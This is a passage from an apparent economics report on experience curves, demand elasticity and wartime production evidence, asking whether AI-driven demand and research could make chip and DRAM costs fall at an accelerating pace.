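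Suppose a component affects nothing else, and a new version is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $1. If the current version costs 10 cents, one attempt in ten produces a cheaper one, and a success halves the cost on average. At 5 cents, only one attempt in twenty succeeds. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.

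If every change affects three components, their new costs all have to be low at once. Halving their total cost makes the next success eight times as rare, so the exponent drops to 1/3. This gives a learning rate of about 21%, close to the old rule of thumb for aircraft. The general formula is

exponent = 1 / (difficulty × design complexity)

Difficulty is how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. In the simplest case, design complexity is the number of components that each change affects. The total number of components has no effect on the exponent, so even a product with a huge number of components can improve quickly if each change affects only a few of them.

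In most real designs, some components are harder than others to change independently, and the one that is hardest to improve eventually determines how fast overall costs fall. It can also make progress erratic. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design in which the slowest component could improve only through changes that affected at least four components at once. Costs barely moved for long periods and then dropped suddenly. In a real cost record, an analyst could easily mistake a drop like this for a lasting increase in the learning rate, even though the underlying process had not changed.

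Evidence from energy technologies broadly fits the model. Malhotra and Schmidt told Roberts in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* that design complexity and the need for customisation are two reasons why some clean energy technologies get cheaper more slowly than others. Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan compared 41 energy-related technologies and found that costs tended to fall faster for those with smaller units, according to HIMS's *Think small learn fast might be the way to go* (2020). Manufacturers of small products can usually make many identical copies and try out changes cheaply, though unit size isn't the same as design complexity.

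The chip production loop depends on building fabs, which are enormous and complicated, whereas chips are small and mass-produced. The high exponents of transistors and DRAM may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly fab construction would get cheaper. Nagy and colleagues quote a 2004 estimate that the cost of a fab was doubling every three years, although newer fabs also made better chips.

The model of design complexity relates cost to the number of attempts at improvement, and its exponent equals w only if attempts rise in proportion to cumulative production. AI could break that link by testing many more designs for each chip sold. Ten times as many total attempts would cut cost by 90% if every component were independent, but by only about 54% if each change affected three components. Either gain would be a one-time reduction unless attempts also kept growing faster than before. AI might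 do better by choosing promising changes instead of the random ones assumed in the model.

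## When does cheaper hardware make its own improvement accelerate?

An experience curve shows how cost falls as production grows, but it doesn't explain why production grows. One reason is that people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The extra production then lowers the cost again, which makes a loop.

DRAM has an experience-curve exponent of 0.68, so its cost falls by about 38% each time cumulative production doubles. Each doubling requires twice as many chips as the last, so it takes less time only if factories more than double the number of chips they make per year. Progress therefore accelerates if a 38% price cut leads people to buy 2.3 times as many chips a year, but slows if they buy only 1.6 times as many.

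### The condition for acceleration

Economists measure the response of buyers with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. If e is constant and price stays proportional to cost, Wright's law and an equation for demand describe the loop:

cost = constant × X^(−w)

yearly production = constant × cost^(−e)

Here X is cumulative production. Putting the first equation into the second gives

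yearly production = constant × X^(w × e)

Yearly production is the rate at which X grows, so this is Moravec's equation with w × e as the exponent p. Growth is exponential if w × e is 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Below 1, the loop still lowers costs, but more and more slowly. For DRAM with e = 1, each doubling of cumulative production takes about 25% longer than the one before.

Growth therefore accelerates only if e is above 1/w.

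| Product | w | Growth accelerates if e is above |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| DRAM | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| Median of the 51 products | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Solar modules | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Wind turbines | 0.07 | 14 |

These thresholds hold only if production causes the whole fall in cost. If production causes only part of the fall, the relevant w is smaller and the thresholds are higher.

The condition is stricter than the one for Jevons' paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the paradox occurs when e is above 1, because total spending then rises as the price falls. If e were 1.2 for DRAM, each price cut would raise total spending on memory, but w × e would be only 0.82, so growth would slow.

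### How strongly buyers respond to price

Estimates for memory chips fall on both sides of the threshold. In the mid-1980s, economists put the elasticity of US demand at about 1.8, which would make w × e about 1.2. Between 1978 and 1981, when 16-kilobit chips dominated the market, prices fell by about 76% and sales rose about tenfold, which implies a roughly similar elasticity of 1.6 if lower prices were the only reason sales rose. Later elasticity estimates for the 64-kilobit, 256-kilobit and 1-megabit generations are close to 1, well below the threshold.

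The higher figures probably overstate how much total demand for memory responds to price. Some buyers of a new generation of chips are switching from the previous one, and some would have bought more memory even at the old price because they had found new uses for computers.

The long-term record also points to a lower elasticity. If lower prices caused all of the growth in DRAM production, e was the logarithmic growth rate divided by the rate of price decline, or 0.634/0.446 = 1.42. By Sahal's identity, this ratio is 1/w for any product with steady trends, so the calculation always puts e at the threshold for acceleration. If some of the growth in demand had other causes, the true e was lower.

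If e had been well above the threshold, growth would have visibly accelerated. For transistors, an elasticity of 1.8 would make w × e about 1.5. Starting from the industry's average growth rate, the equation would then reach infinite production in just over three years, but actual production grew exponentially at a fairly steady rate for 38 years. Either demand was less elastic than that or production caused only part of the fall in cost. Lafond and colleagues warn that the two explanations are hard to separate, because when demand is elastic, lower prices raise production at the same time as production lowers prices.

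Demand for memory responds much less to price over months than over years. The Chip Insider's *DRAM Bubbles* (2010) calls the market "highly price inelastic", since prices collapse when manufacturers add capacity while demand is weakening. Demand also held up when prices rose. According to Design & Reuse's *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?*, the price per gigabit rose 47% in the year to January 2018, but the amount of memory sold still grew by an average of 13% a year over the last nine months of that period. Computer makers can't redesign their products every time the price of memory changes, but they can over several years, so the long-term elasticity matters more for a hardware loop.

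For finished electronics, the link between experience and sales looks weak. Hossain's *Diffusion and experience curve pricing of new products* compared the experience curves of 20 consumer products with the share of US households that owned each one after seven years. Satellite television equipment had a learning rate of about 25% but reached only 16% of households, while CD players had a rate of 8% and reached 56%. Across all 20 products, the steepness of the experience curve explained only about 2% of the variation in ownership. These figures don't measure e, because the products also differed in starting price and usefulness. Bass (1980), an earlier study of fewer products, did find that experience sped up adoption.

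### Demand for AI computing

Demirer and colleagues estimated elasticities for AI from daily sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices, so the researchers could compare each company's sales.

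A simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55, but this estimate was biased because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. Comparing only hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Also controlling for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity raised it to 1.11.

Even an elasticity of 1.11 is below the threshold for transistors, and the elasticity of the whole market is probably lower still, because a developer who switches to a cheaper host increases that host's token sales but not the total. Some of the switching was automatic, since OpenRouter's software can choose a host partly by price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Jevons' paradox is unlikely in the short run. They leave open a larger response over several years, as firms decide where to use AI, and cite the huge growth in tokens sold as evidence for it.

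Other estimates for AI services are also sensitive to assumptions. In one demand model, the elasticity rises from 0.78 to 1.10 when the assumed potential market is a quarter smaller.

Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence about e. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only their developers or licensed partners can offer, had about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the price of open ones. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 trillion tokens from the same marketplace and described the elasticity as weak, in a passage that Tunguz (2025) quotes. But a developer who rejects a cheap model because it is worse or less trusted might still use far more AI if the price of their preferred model fell.

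Even a good estimate for tokens would not apply to chips. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years. At Epoch AI's rate of hardware improvement, the price of computation would have fallen by less than half over the same period, so almost all of the fall had other causes, such as more efficient models. If a model needs a tenth of the computation per token and people buy ten times as many tokens, chip use stays the same.

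Hardware is also only part of the price of a token. If it makes up half, a 10% fall in hardware cost makes tokens 5% cheaper. Hardware purchases then respond to hardware prices only about half as strongly as token purchases respond to token prices, unless developers also switch to models that use more computation.

### Steady growth below the threshold

Below the threshold, progress can continue at a steady pace if spending grows for other reasons. Suppose total spending on a product grows at a logarithmic rate g. Production then grows at g plus the rate at which cost falls, because each dollar buys more every year. Once growth is steady, cost falls at w times the growth rate of production, so

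growth of production = g + w × growth of production

Solving this gives

growth of production = g / (1 − w)

yearly cost decline = w × g / (1 − w)

The formulas apply when w is below 1. If w is above 1, even constant spending produces acceleration.

For DRAM, spending growth of 0.2 a year gives a cost decline of about 0.43, and growth of 0.4 gives 0.85. The table shows three products, with the logarithmic rates converted to percentages in brackets.

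| Product | w | Yearly cost decline if g = 0.2 | Yearly cost decline if g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.38 | 0.12 (12%) | 0.25 (22%) |
| DRAM | 0.68 | 0.43 (35%) | 0.85 (57%) |
| Transistors | 0.85 | 1.13 (68%) | 2.27 (90%) |

The figures for g = 0.2 are close to the historical figures for DRAM and solar modules, whose costs fell by 36% and 11% a year. Spending on both grew at roughly 0.2 a year (the growth of cumulative production minus the rate of price decline). The cost of a transistor fell by only 39% a year because spending grew at only about 0.08. The agreement between these figures follows from Sahal's identity, so it is not evidence that production caused the decline.

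The formula is very sensitive to w when w is close to 1. At g = 0.2, lowering w from 0.85 to 0.68 cuts the yearly decline from 1.13 to 0.43. So a small error in the exponent, or in the share of it that production causes, can greatly change a forecast.

Faster spending growth takes time to have its full effect because cumulative production includes years of past output, so its growth rate changes slowly. If spending on DRAM suddenly started to grow at 0.4 a year instead of 0.2, the annual rate of cost decline would rise from 0.43 to about 0.64 in a little under three years and to about 0.75 after five. It would then level off near 0.85, so costs would end up falling faster, but the decline would not keep accelerating.

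A single jump in spending has a smaller effect. If spending doubled once and then went back to growing at 0.2 a year, cost would eventually be about 77% below its old path. This is a level shift that puts the industry only about three and a half years ahead of schedule.

Cost declines can keep accelerating in this way only if spending growth keeps rising. Even constant growth of 0.4 a year is hard to sustain, because at that rate an industry with $100 billion in yearly sales would reach $10 trillion in less than 12 years.

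### What AI adds to the loop

Computers and memory chips have always been part of a loop like this. AI could strengthen it because chips that run AI can do work that earns money, which their owners can spend on more chips.

Suppose each chip always earns the same income, however many chips there are, and owners spend a fixed share of it on new ones. If old chips stay in use, doubling the number of chips doubles spending. Experience also makes each new chip cheaper, so yearly production more than doubles:

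yearly production = constant × X^(1 + w)

The exponent is above 1 for any positive w, so growth always accelerates.

Constant income per chip is a very strong assumption, though. As chips become more abundant, their owners would normally run out of the most valuable work and have to charge less. If e is now the elasticity of demand for the use of chips, doubling the number of chips multiplies the income from each by 2^(−1/e). The exponent in the equation falls from 1 + w to 1 + w − 1/e, which is above 1 only if w × e is above 1. This is the same condition as before, so reinvesting the income doesn't by itself make acceleration easier.

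AI has to change demand as well, which it could do by learning to perform more kinds of work, so that people keep finding valuable uses for cheaper computing. This would raise e and bring the exponent closer to 1 + w. AI that gets better without getting cheaper can also raise spending, which appears in the steady-growth formula as a higher g.

Demand may be especially elastic around the price at which a new technology starts to undercut an old one. *FTT:Power* (Mercure, 2012) models this for electricity. Investors compare the costs of different kinds of power station, which vary from place to place, so they first choose a new technology only where it is cheap. Once it passes a competitiveness threshold, more sales lower its cost, which increases sales further, in what Mercure calls an avalanche. Something similar could happen if running AI became cheaper than paying people for a wide range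 of jobs. The avalanche in Mercure's model ends when the new technology has taken over its market, and replacing long-lived power stations takes decades.

The chip production loop could grow without buyers, since fully automated production can expand in proportion to its own size. Experience also reduces the work needed for each unit, which again gives an exponent of 1 + w, where w is the combined exponent for everything the loop has to build.

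The size of w still determines how soon acceleration matters. If the loop initially grows at 0.2 a year, the equation reaches infinity after about 7 years with DRAM's exponent and about 71 years with that of wind turbines. Fabs are large and complex, so their exponent could be closer to that of wind turbines. Ord's argument about generation times also applies, since a new fab contributes nothing until it is finished.

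### What slows the loop down

Demand may become less elastic as AI spreads. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) divides users into four groups. Independent developers trying out ideas respond strongly to price, and users of consumer chatbots respond moderately. Companies that have built AI into their software respond less, and demand from systems such as self-driving cars hardly changes with price, because they need AI running continuously. If the last two groups make up a growing share of the market, e falls. A loop could then start above the threshold and later drop below it. However, the paper doesn't measure these elasticities, and it leaves out new uses that become worthwhile only at lower prices.

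Supply can also limit the loop, as it did in 2026. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as calling the company "supply constrained", and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting too little capacity through 2027. During a shortage, sellers have little reason to pass lower costs on to buyers. Even if they did, people couldn't buy more computing until companies had built more fabs and data centres. The equations above describe such a period poorly because they assume that price follows cost and that production immediately meets demand.

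Longer-lasting shortages of inputs raise the threshold itself. Suppose that doubling yearly production makes electricity, materials or skilled labour scarcer, which raises the cost of a chip by 2^s. Experience continues to lower cost by 2^(−w) for each doubling of cumulative production. The condition for acceleration then becomes

e × (w − s) > 1

If doubling yearly production raises the cost of DRAM by 15%, s is 0.2, and the threshold for e rises from 1.47 to about 2.1. If s is at least as large as w, no elasticity is high enough. New mines, power stations and training programmes can reduce s over time, but if demand grows faster than they add supply, the shortage gets worse.

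Physical limits eventually stop the loop even if demand for chips is unlimited. Ord represents these limits with a braking term. If performance would otherwise grow at a rate f, the simplest version subtracts f²/K from that rate, where K is a large constant. The term removes 1% of the growth when f is 1% of K, so early data would look almost exactly like unlimited acceleration. It removes half of the growth when f is half of K, and all of it when f equals K.

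Improvement in chips could slow well before computing reaches physical limits, because even the best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows. A different kind of hardware could then restart progress. It would probably begin with little production experience, so its first few doublings of cumulative production would require few units, but it would have to compete with silicon chips that had already become very cheap.

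## Does production itself cause costs to fall?

If making more DRAM causes all of the fall in its cost, then doubling the growth rate of spending eventually doubles the yearly rate at which cost falls. If production causes only half of the fall, the same change in spending increases that rate by about a quarter. Ordinary cost records fit both possibilities equally well, so economists have looked for evidence in an unusual period, the Second World War.

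### Why ordinary cost records can't settle it

An experience curve can slope downward even when production has no effect on cost, because falling costs lower prices, which increases demand and therefore production. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to cumulative production, such as better materials from another industry, and a simple experience curve includes these reductions in the apparent effect of production.

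An obvious remedy is to combine Wright's law with a time trend, the fixed yearly fall in cost of the generalised Moore's law:

cost = constant × X^(−b) × exp(−a × time)

Here X is cumulative production, a is the time trend, and b is the exponent for production's causal effect on cost, which may differ from the fitted exponent w.

It is usually hard to measure a and b separately because cumulative production grows at a nearly constant rate over time. If production grows by 10% a year, a year of output 20% below trend lowers the cumulative total by less than 2%. A small change in the data or method can therefore change whether most of the cost decline is attributed to production or to the time trend.

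Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that fitted exponents are therefore generally too large. The paper is about models of energy and climate policy, but the argument applies to any product. Suppose demand has a price elasticity of e and would grow at a rate d if the price stayed the same. When all the trends are steady, the exponent that a researcher would fit is

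fitted w = (a + b × d) / (a × e + d)

Without a time trend, the fitted w equals b. With one, it is larger than b whenever b × e is below 1.

The table applies this formula to three imaginary versions of the DRAM industry, all with e = 1 and d = 0.2.

| How much of the cost decline production causes | b | a | Yearly cost decline | Yearly growth of production | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
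| Half | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| None | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

All three versions fit DRAM's actual rates (0.446 and 0.634) well. In the last version, DRAM has a steep experience curve only because it gets cheaper for reasons other than production, and people then buy more of it.

### Wartime production as a natural experiment

To separate the effect of production from other causes of falling costs, researchers need a case where production changed for reasons other than cost, and where it rose and fell instead of growing steadily. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found both conditions in US military production during the Second World War.

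US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and battlefield needs determined most of what the armed forces ordered. In 1940, officials had 12 criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 they had three, and price was not one of them. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production then levelled off and fell as the war neared its end, while time and cumulative production continued to increase.

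Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets:

- **Labour per unit:** 152 monthly series of the hours needed to make one unit. They cover 124 aircraft series, most of them for one model at one plant, as well as five types of ship and 23 products from Ford's archives, mostly vehicles.
- **Unit costs:** an early and a late cost for each of 523 products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
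- **Contract prices:** monthly price indices for branches of the War Department from January 1942 to August 1945.

They also had to estimate how much manufacturers had made before the war. In their 2021 online appendix, they put pre-war production at about a fifth of wartime production for aircraft, twice wartime production for trucks, and zero for aircraft bombs.

The method compares changes in cost with changes in experience. The equation attributes cost declines to experience if costs fall faster in months when cumulative production grows faster, and to the time trend if they fall at the same pace regardless of how fast production grows. The handbook has only two costs per product, so the comparison there is mainly between products whose experience grew by different amounts. The main estimates assume that all products within a dataset have the same exponent and time trend.

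| Dataset | Exponent without a time trend | Exponent with a time trend (95% range) | Trend's share of the cost decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 0.25 | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.26) | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.10 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.19 | 0.11 (0 to 0.22) | 54% |

The ranges follow from the standard errors in the paper. Adding a trend lowered the exponent in all three datasets, as Nordhaus's argument implies, and by more than 40% in two of them. But the exponents changed far less than in Nordhaus's own data, where adding a trend could change them more than tenfold.

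Lafond and colleagues conclude in both the earlier and published (2022) versions of their study that experience and the time trend mattered about equally. Different assumptions about pre-war production often raise the trend's share, but only implausible ones raise it above about 70%.

The equal split averages quite different results. For aircraft, ships and vehicles, experience accounts for two thirds of the fall in the labour required. The contract prices are much weaker evidence because the range for the exponent reaches zero and the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own trend. That dataset also leaves out the Quartermaster branch, whose prices rose. The branch bought common goods such as clothing, which manufacturers had already made in huge quantities before the war.

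The time trend is also hard to interpret. In the labour data it is 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year, which seems far too fast for general technological progress. It probably includes new machinery and better management that reached many factories at about the same time. Much of this would not have happened without the surge in orders, so higher demand may have caused more than half of the improvement.

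### What changed inside the factories

Liberty ships were long a standard example of learning from experience. American yards built more than 2,500 of these cargo ships to a single basic design, and labour per ship fell sharply. Rapping's influential 1965 study found that productivity rose with the number of ships a yard had already built. However, Rapping had no direct data on equipment and instead used the number of berths in each yard, which hardly changed.

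Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected data on the actual investment. Including it substantially changed the estimates of learning, and some of the apparent productivity gain came at the expense of quality. Thompson's 1997 draft had gone further, finding almost nothing left for learning to explain at Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles.

The Calship yard started building ships before it was complete. It later added prefabrication areas, welding equipment and larger cranes, and its two founding investments made up only a third of the total eventually invested. More than a tenth of all Liberty ships developed fractures, and ships built with less labour were more likely to have them.

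The investment at Calship mostly followed new orders, so demand did raise productivity, but through equipment that cost money. Labour per ship fell by 73% between the yard's first and last Liberty ships, from 1.7 million hours to 475,000, while the cost per ship fell by only 29%, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million. An experience curve based on labour data can therefore be much steeper than one based on cost data.

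At the Boeing plant that made B-17 bombers, equipment explains much less. Mishina found that nearly all of it was in place by the end of 1942, before most of the growth in output. Boeing had planned for 75 aircraft a month but reached 362. Individual workers' experience can't explain the growth either, because many skilled workers had left and their replacements rarely stayed long. Mishina instead credits changes in how the plant organised work. Parts fitted together better, so workers spent less time correcting them. Aircraft took about half a month to move through the building in 1944, down from a month and a half in late 1942.

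The best predictor of labour per aircraft was the highest monthly output the plant had ever achieved. Once Mishina accounted for this record, cumulative production had no clear effect. The plant seems to have become more efficient by scaling up, because higher output exposed problems that managers then had to solve. When Boeing cut production, labour per aircraft rose by 39% between August and December 1944, even though cumulative production was still growing. Some of this increase may have come from the plant's switch to a newer bomber, the B-29.

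Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's finding does not generalise to the rest of their data. For example, Ford's production of its M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour per car continued to fall.

In an industry whose output keeps growing, record output and cumulative production rise together, so both explanations predict falling costs. If output levels off, Wright's law predicts slower progress, while Mishina's result implies that learning stops until output sets a new record. A chip production loop would avoid this problem only while its output kept growing.

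*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) also found that pressure to produce more was important. The study covers 61 wartime aircraft plants and addresses a weakness in most earlier work, which is that the government tended to give orders to plants it expected to deliver quickly. Ordinary learning-curve estimates for these plants show clear signs of this reverse causation. Most of the labour data series that Lafond and colleagues used also come from aircraft plants, so reverse causation could affect them too, and the two-thirds share for experience may be too high.

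To get around the problem, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. If the armed forces wanted more bombers, for example, every bomber plant tended to get more orders, whether or not it was efficient. Ilzetzki therefore predicted demand at each plant from the output of the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. Each additional 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent, even after accounting for more intensive use of machinery.

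The gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants that were already close to full capacity at the start of the war. Managers at these plants had more reason to look for improvements, because they couldn't easily meet new orders by adding shifts. They adopted production-line methods, sent more work to other factories, and tried to reduce absenteeism. A chip shortage could similarly give manufacturers a strong reason to increase the output of each fab.

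### Research behind the curve

Some experience curves may mainly reflect research. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (2000) studied 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company, using detailed records of costs and research. Costs fell most reliably with experience for the chemicals whose production processes the company had deliberately tried to improve, especially through research. Production experience generally did not prompt or guide this research.

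Cumulative production still predicted costs because products that had sold well tended to be those the company expected to keep selling. A research project that costs $100,000 and saves $1 per unit is worthwhile only if the company expects to sell more than 100,000 units. An experience curve can therefore arise even if nobody learns anything from production.

In this explanation, expected sales matter more than past production. A chipmaker confident of future demand could start the research before making any extra chips. AI could also make the research cheaper. If it cut the cost of the project above to $10,000, the project would be worthwhile even for 20,000 units, so unit cost could fall without any rise in sales.

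Technologies can also improve before anyone sells them. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 science-based technologies. In a later summary in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Funk attributes most of the rapid improvements to new materials that made better use of a physical effect. Commercial production can't have caused improvements that came before it. This is encouraging for AI research on new kinds of chip, but the evidence comes from an early stage of development, so we can infer little from it about a mature product such as DRAM.

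### The DRAM loop with half the exponent

The earlier formula for steady growth can include a time trend. If total spending grows at a rate g, then

yearly cost decline = (a + b × g) / (1 − b)

If DRAM's cost decline is split equally between production and the time trend, the exponent b is 0.34 and the trend a is 0.22. At g = 0.2, costs fall at a rate of (0.22 + 0.068) / 0.66 = 0.44. At g = 0.4, the rate is (0.22 + 0.136) / 0.66 = 0.54, which is about 24% faster.

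| How much of the cost decline production causes | Yearly cost decline if g = 0.2 | Yearly cost decline if g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 (35%) | 0.85 (57%) |
| Half | 0.44 (35%) | 0.54 (42%) |
| None | 0.43 (35%) | 0.43 (35%) |

Halving the exponent removes about three quarters of the effect of faster spending growth, because each extra chip lowers cost by less, and the smaller fall in cost then leads to fewer extra chips. If production causes the whole decline in cost, ten years at the new steady pace would make DRAM about 70 times cheaper than it would have been without the faster spending growth, compared with only 2.8 times cheaper if production causes half the decline.

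The other wartime estimates give a range around this result. Doubling g speeds up the decline by about 39% if the trend share is 33%, as in the labour data, and by about 18% if the share is 60%, as in the unit costs.

Acceleration also becomes much less likely. With b at 0.34, it would require a price elasticity of demand above 2.9, compared with 1.47 for the full exponent. Even the high estimates for memory chips from the 1980s were only about 1.8.

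However, a smaller role for production does not necessarily weaken the chip technology loop. If AI research doubled the time trend from 0.22 to 0.44 while spending growth stayed at 0.2, the yearly cost decline would rise by about three quarters, from 0.44 to 0.77. That increase is roughly three times the effect of doubling spending growth.

### From wartime factories to chips

An equal split is a reasonable assumption for exploring the DRAM loop, but it isn't an estimate for chips. The effect of experience varied widely even among wartime products. In the two datasets that cover costs and prices, the average cost fell by only about 9% a year, compared with 36% for DRAM.

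Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, while chipmakers regularly replace their products and processes. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 1999) found that aircraft makers' production experience lost value over time and only partly carried over to the next generation of aircraft. If this is also true of chips, cumulative production overstates how much experience is still useful, and production may cause less than half of the cost decline.

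Other differences point the opposite way. Many wartime contracts reimbursed manufacturers for their costs, so manufacturers had little direct reason to cut them. Chipmakers, by contrast, can earn higher profits or win customers from competitors by cutting costs.

The time trend may also depend more on demand in chipmaking than it did in wartime production. A trend of 0.22 a year means that DRAM would get about 20% cheaper each year even without production experience, whereas the corresponding trend in wartime unit costs was only about 5%. Progress in other industries seems unlikely to lower the cost of memory that quickly, so much of the trend would probably have to come from research by chipmakers and their suppliers, who fund it largely from sales. If so, faster spending growth would also raise the trend, and costs would eventually fall faster than the fixed-trend calculation suggests.

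## What has set the pace of progress in chipmaking?

Chipmakers fund much of their research from sales, so research and production have grown together for decades. This makes it hard to tell which one made chips cheaper. It is easier to tell within a single generation of chips, where output starts near zero and rises quickly, and most of the early fall in cost comes from making fewer faulty chips.

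### How a new process becomes cheap

The working chips on a wafer have to bear the cost of the faulty ones too:

cost per working chip = wafer cost / (chips per wafer × yield)

Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, applied this formula to memory chips that cost about $15 each before accounting for faulty ones. Each working chip costs $150 at a yield of 10% and about $17 at 90%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90% of a new chip's output may be faulty at first, and that experience can bring the failure rate below 10%.

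Yields rise because engineers find out why chips fail. A chip may fail because a stray particle landed on the wafer or because a manufacturing step drifted outside its physical tolerances. Drift is the more serious problem in a new process. Engineers often can't identify the faulty step from theory, because the process has more than a hundred steps that affect one another, so they experiment by changing a setting, processing some wafers and comparing the yields.

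Random variation between wafers can hide the effect of such a change. Bohn's *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1995) examined yields at five plants and found high levels of this noise in all but the best. A plant with steadier equipment can learn more from the same number of wafers.

Most companies start work on a manufacturing process in a development fab and later transfer it to a high-volume plant. Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that some of what engineers learn in the development fab is lost in the transfer because it applies only there. Companies lost less if the two plants were close together and had identical equipment.

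The same research found that yields rose faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving, and that making more chips was not enough by itself to raise them. These engineers were scarce, so introducing a new process slowed learning on the fab's older ones. AI that could analyse defects and plan experiments would relieve this shortage. But wafers would still have to go through the fab for each experiment, so the learning period would shrink proportionally less than the time spent on analysis.

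### Learning that starts over

Irwin and Klenow measured how fast memory chips got cheaper within each generation. They used quarterly shipments from 32 companies between 1974 and 1992, covering DRAM chips from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. They had no data on the companies' costs, so they inferred them from market prices, each company's market share and an assumed price elasticity of 1.8. On average, cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience.

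A company learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from a chip made by a competitor. But its competitors together made so many more chips that it learned more from their output than from its own. Knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them.

These estimates have the same weakness that Nordhaus identified in experience curves generally. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate barely changed, at 18%, but the estimate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1%, and that for 4-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of DRAM, found smaller learning effects after accounting for companies that make several products at once.

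Little of this experience carried over to the next generation. Experience with one generation had an economically meaningful effect on the next in only two of seven cases, from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit chips and from 256-kilobit to 1-megabit chips. Seven companies without previous DRAM experience successfully started making 64-kilobit chips, while five experienced ones left the market. *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning-by-Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) found that companies with experience of one process generation were more likely to adopt the next, but found no evidence that experience of older generations helped.

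If learning starts over with each generation, it can't sustain Moore's law by itself. Suppose yield climbs from 10% to 90% in every generation. The cost of a chip falls ninefold each time, but the next generation starts at 10% again, so its chips are no cheaper than their predecessors were at the same stage unless something else has improved. In DRAM, the main improvement was that each new generation stored four times as many bits per chip. This helps explain why the learning rate was about 20% within generations but about 38% in the long-term record across generations.

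The chip production loop faces the same limit. If it only makes more chips of an existing generation, and yield has already reached 90%, raising yield to 100% would cut the cost per working chip by just another 10%. Cheaper equipment and construction could lower that cost further.

### The time between nodes

Each new process node traditionally shrank the smallest features on a chip by 30% in each direction, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, so the cost per transistor also roughly halved. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) calculates that the cost per transistor would fall by 21% a year with a new node every three years, and by almost 30% a year with one every two years.

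New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years from then until 2014. Flamm traces the speedup to SEMATECH, a US research consortium that sponsored a shared roadmap in the early 1990s. A new node needs new optics, materials, machines and software at the same time, and the roadmap helped their makers coordinate.

The roadmap thus appears to have cut the generation time by a third, to two years. In this report's terms that was a rate change, but it did not lead to further acceleration. The interval stayed at two years for nearly two decades and then got longer. Intel introduced its 14-nanometre node in 2014 and, after delays, projected that the 10-nanometre successor would arrive no earlier than late 2019. Competitors were moving faster by then, though their node names were not directly comparable.

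Costs per area also started to rise faster. Manufacturers had previously offset more expensive processing by moving to larger wafers, but the last such move was around 2002, and the next one, planned for about 2012, never happened. Figures that Intel published in 2015 show the result:

| | 2002 | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing cost per area | 1 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 2.49 |
| Area per transistor | 1 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
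| Cost per transistor | 1 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Cost per transistor fell by about 17% a year over this period. If processing costs had stayed flat, it would have fallen by about 23%.

Smaller transistors had also made chips faster, but this benefit faded because denser chips running at higher speeds produced too much heat. On a standard test that runs one task at a time, the performance of Intel's desktop processors rose by 58% a year in the late 1990s, by about a third a year from 2000 to 2004, and by only 17% a year from 2005 to 2016.

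Evidence on transistor costs after 2012 is contradictory. Intel reported that its costs were still falling, but companies that bought chips from other manufacturers complained that their costs had stopped falling or had risen. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre node and waited five years to replace the process they used for graphics chips. In 2015, Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nanometres.

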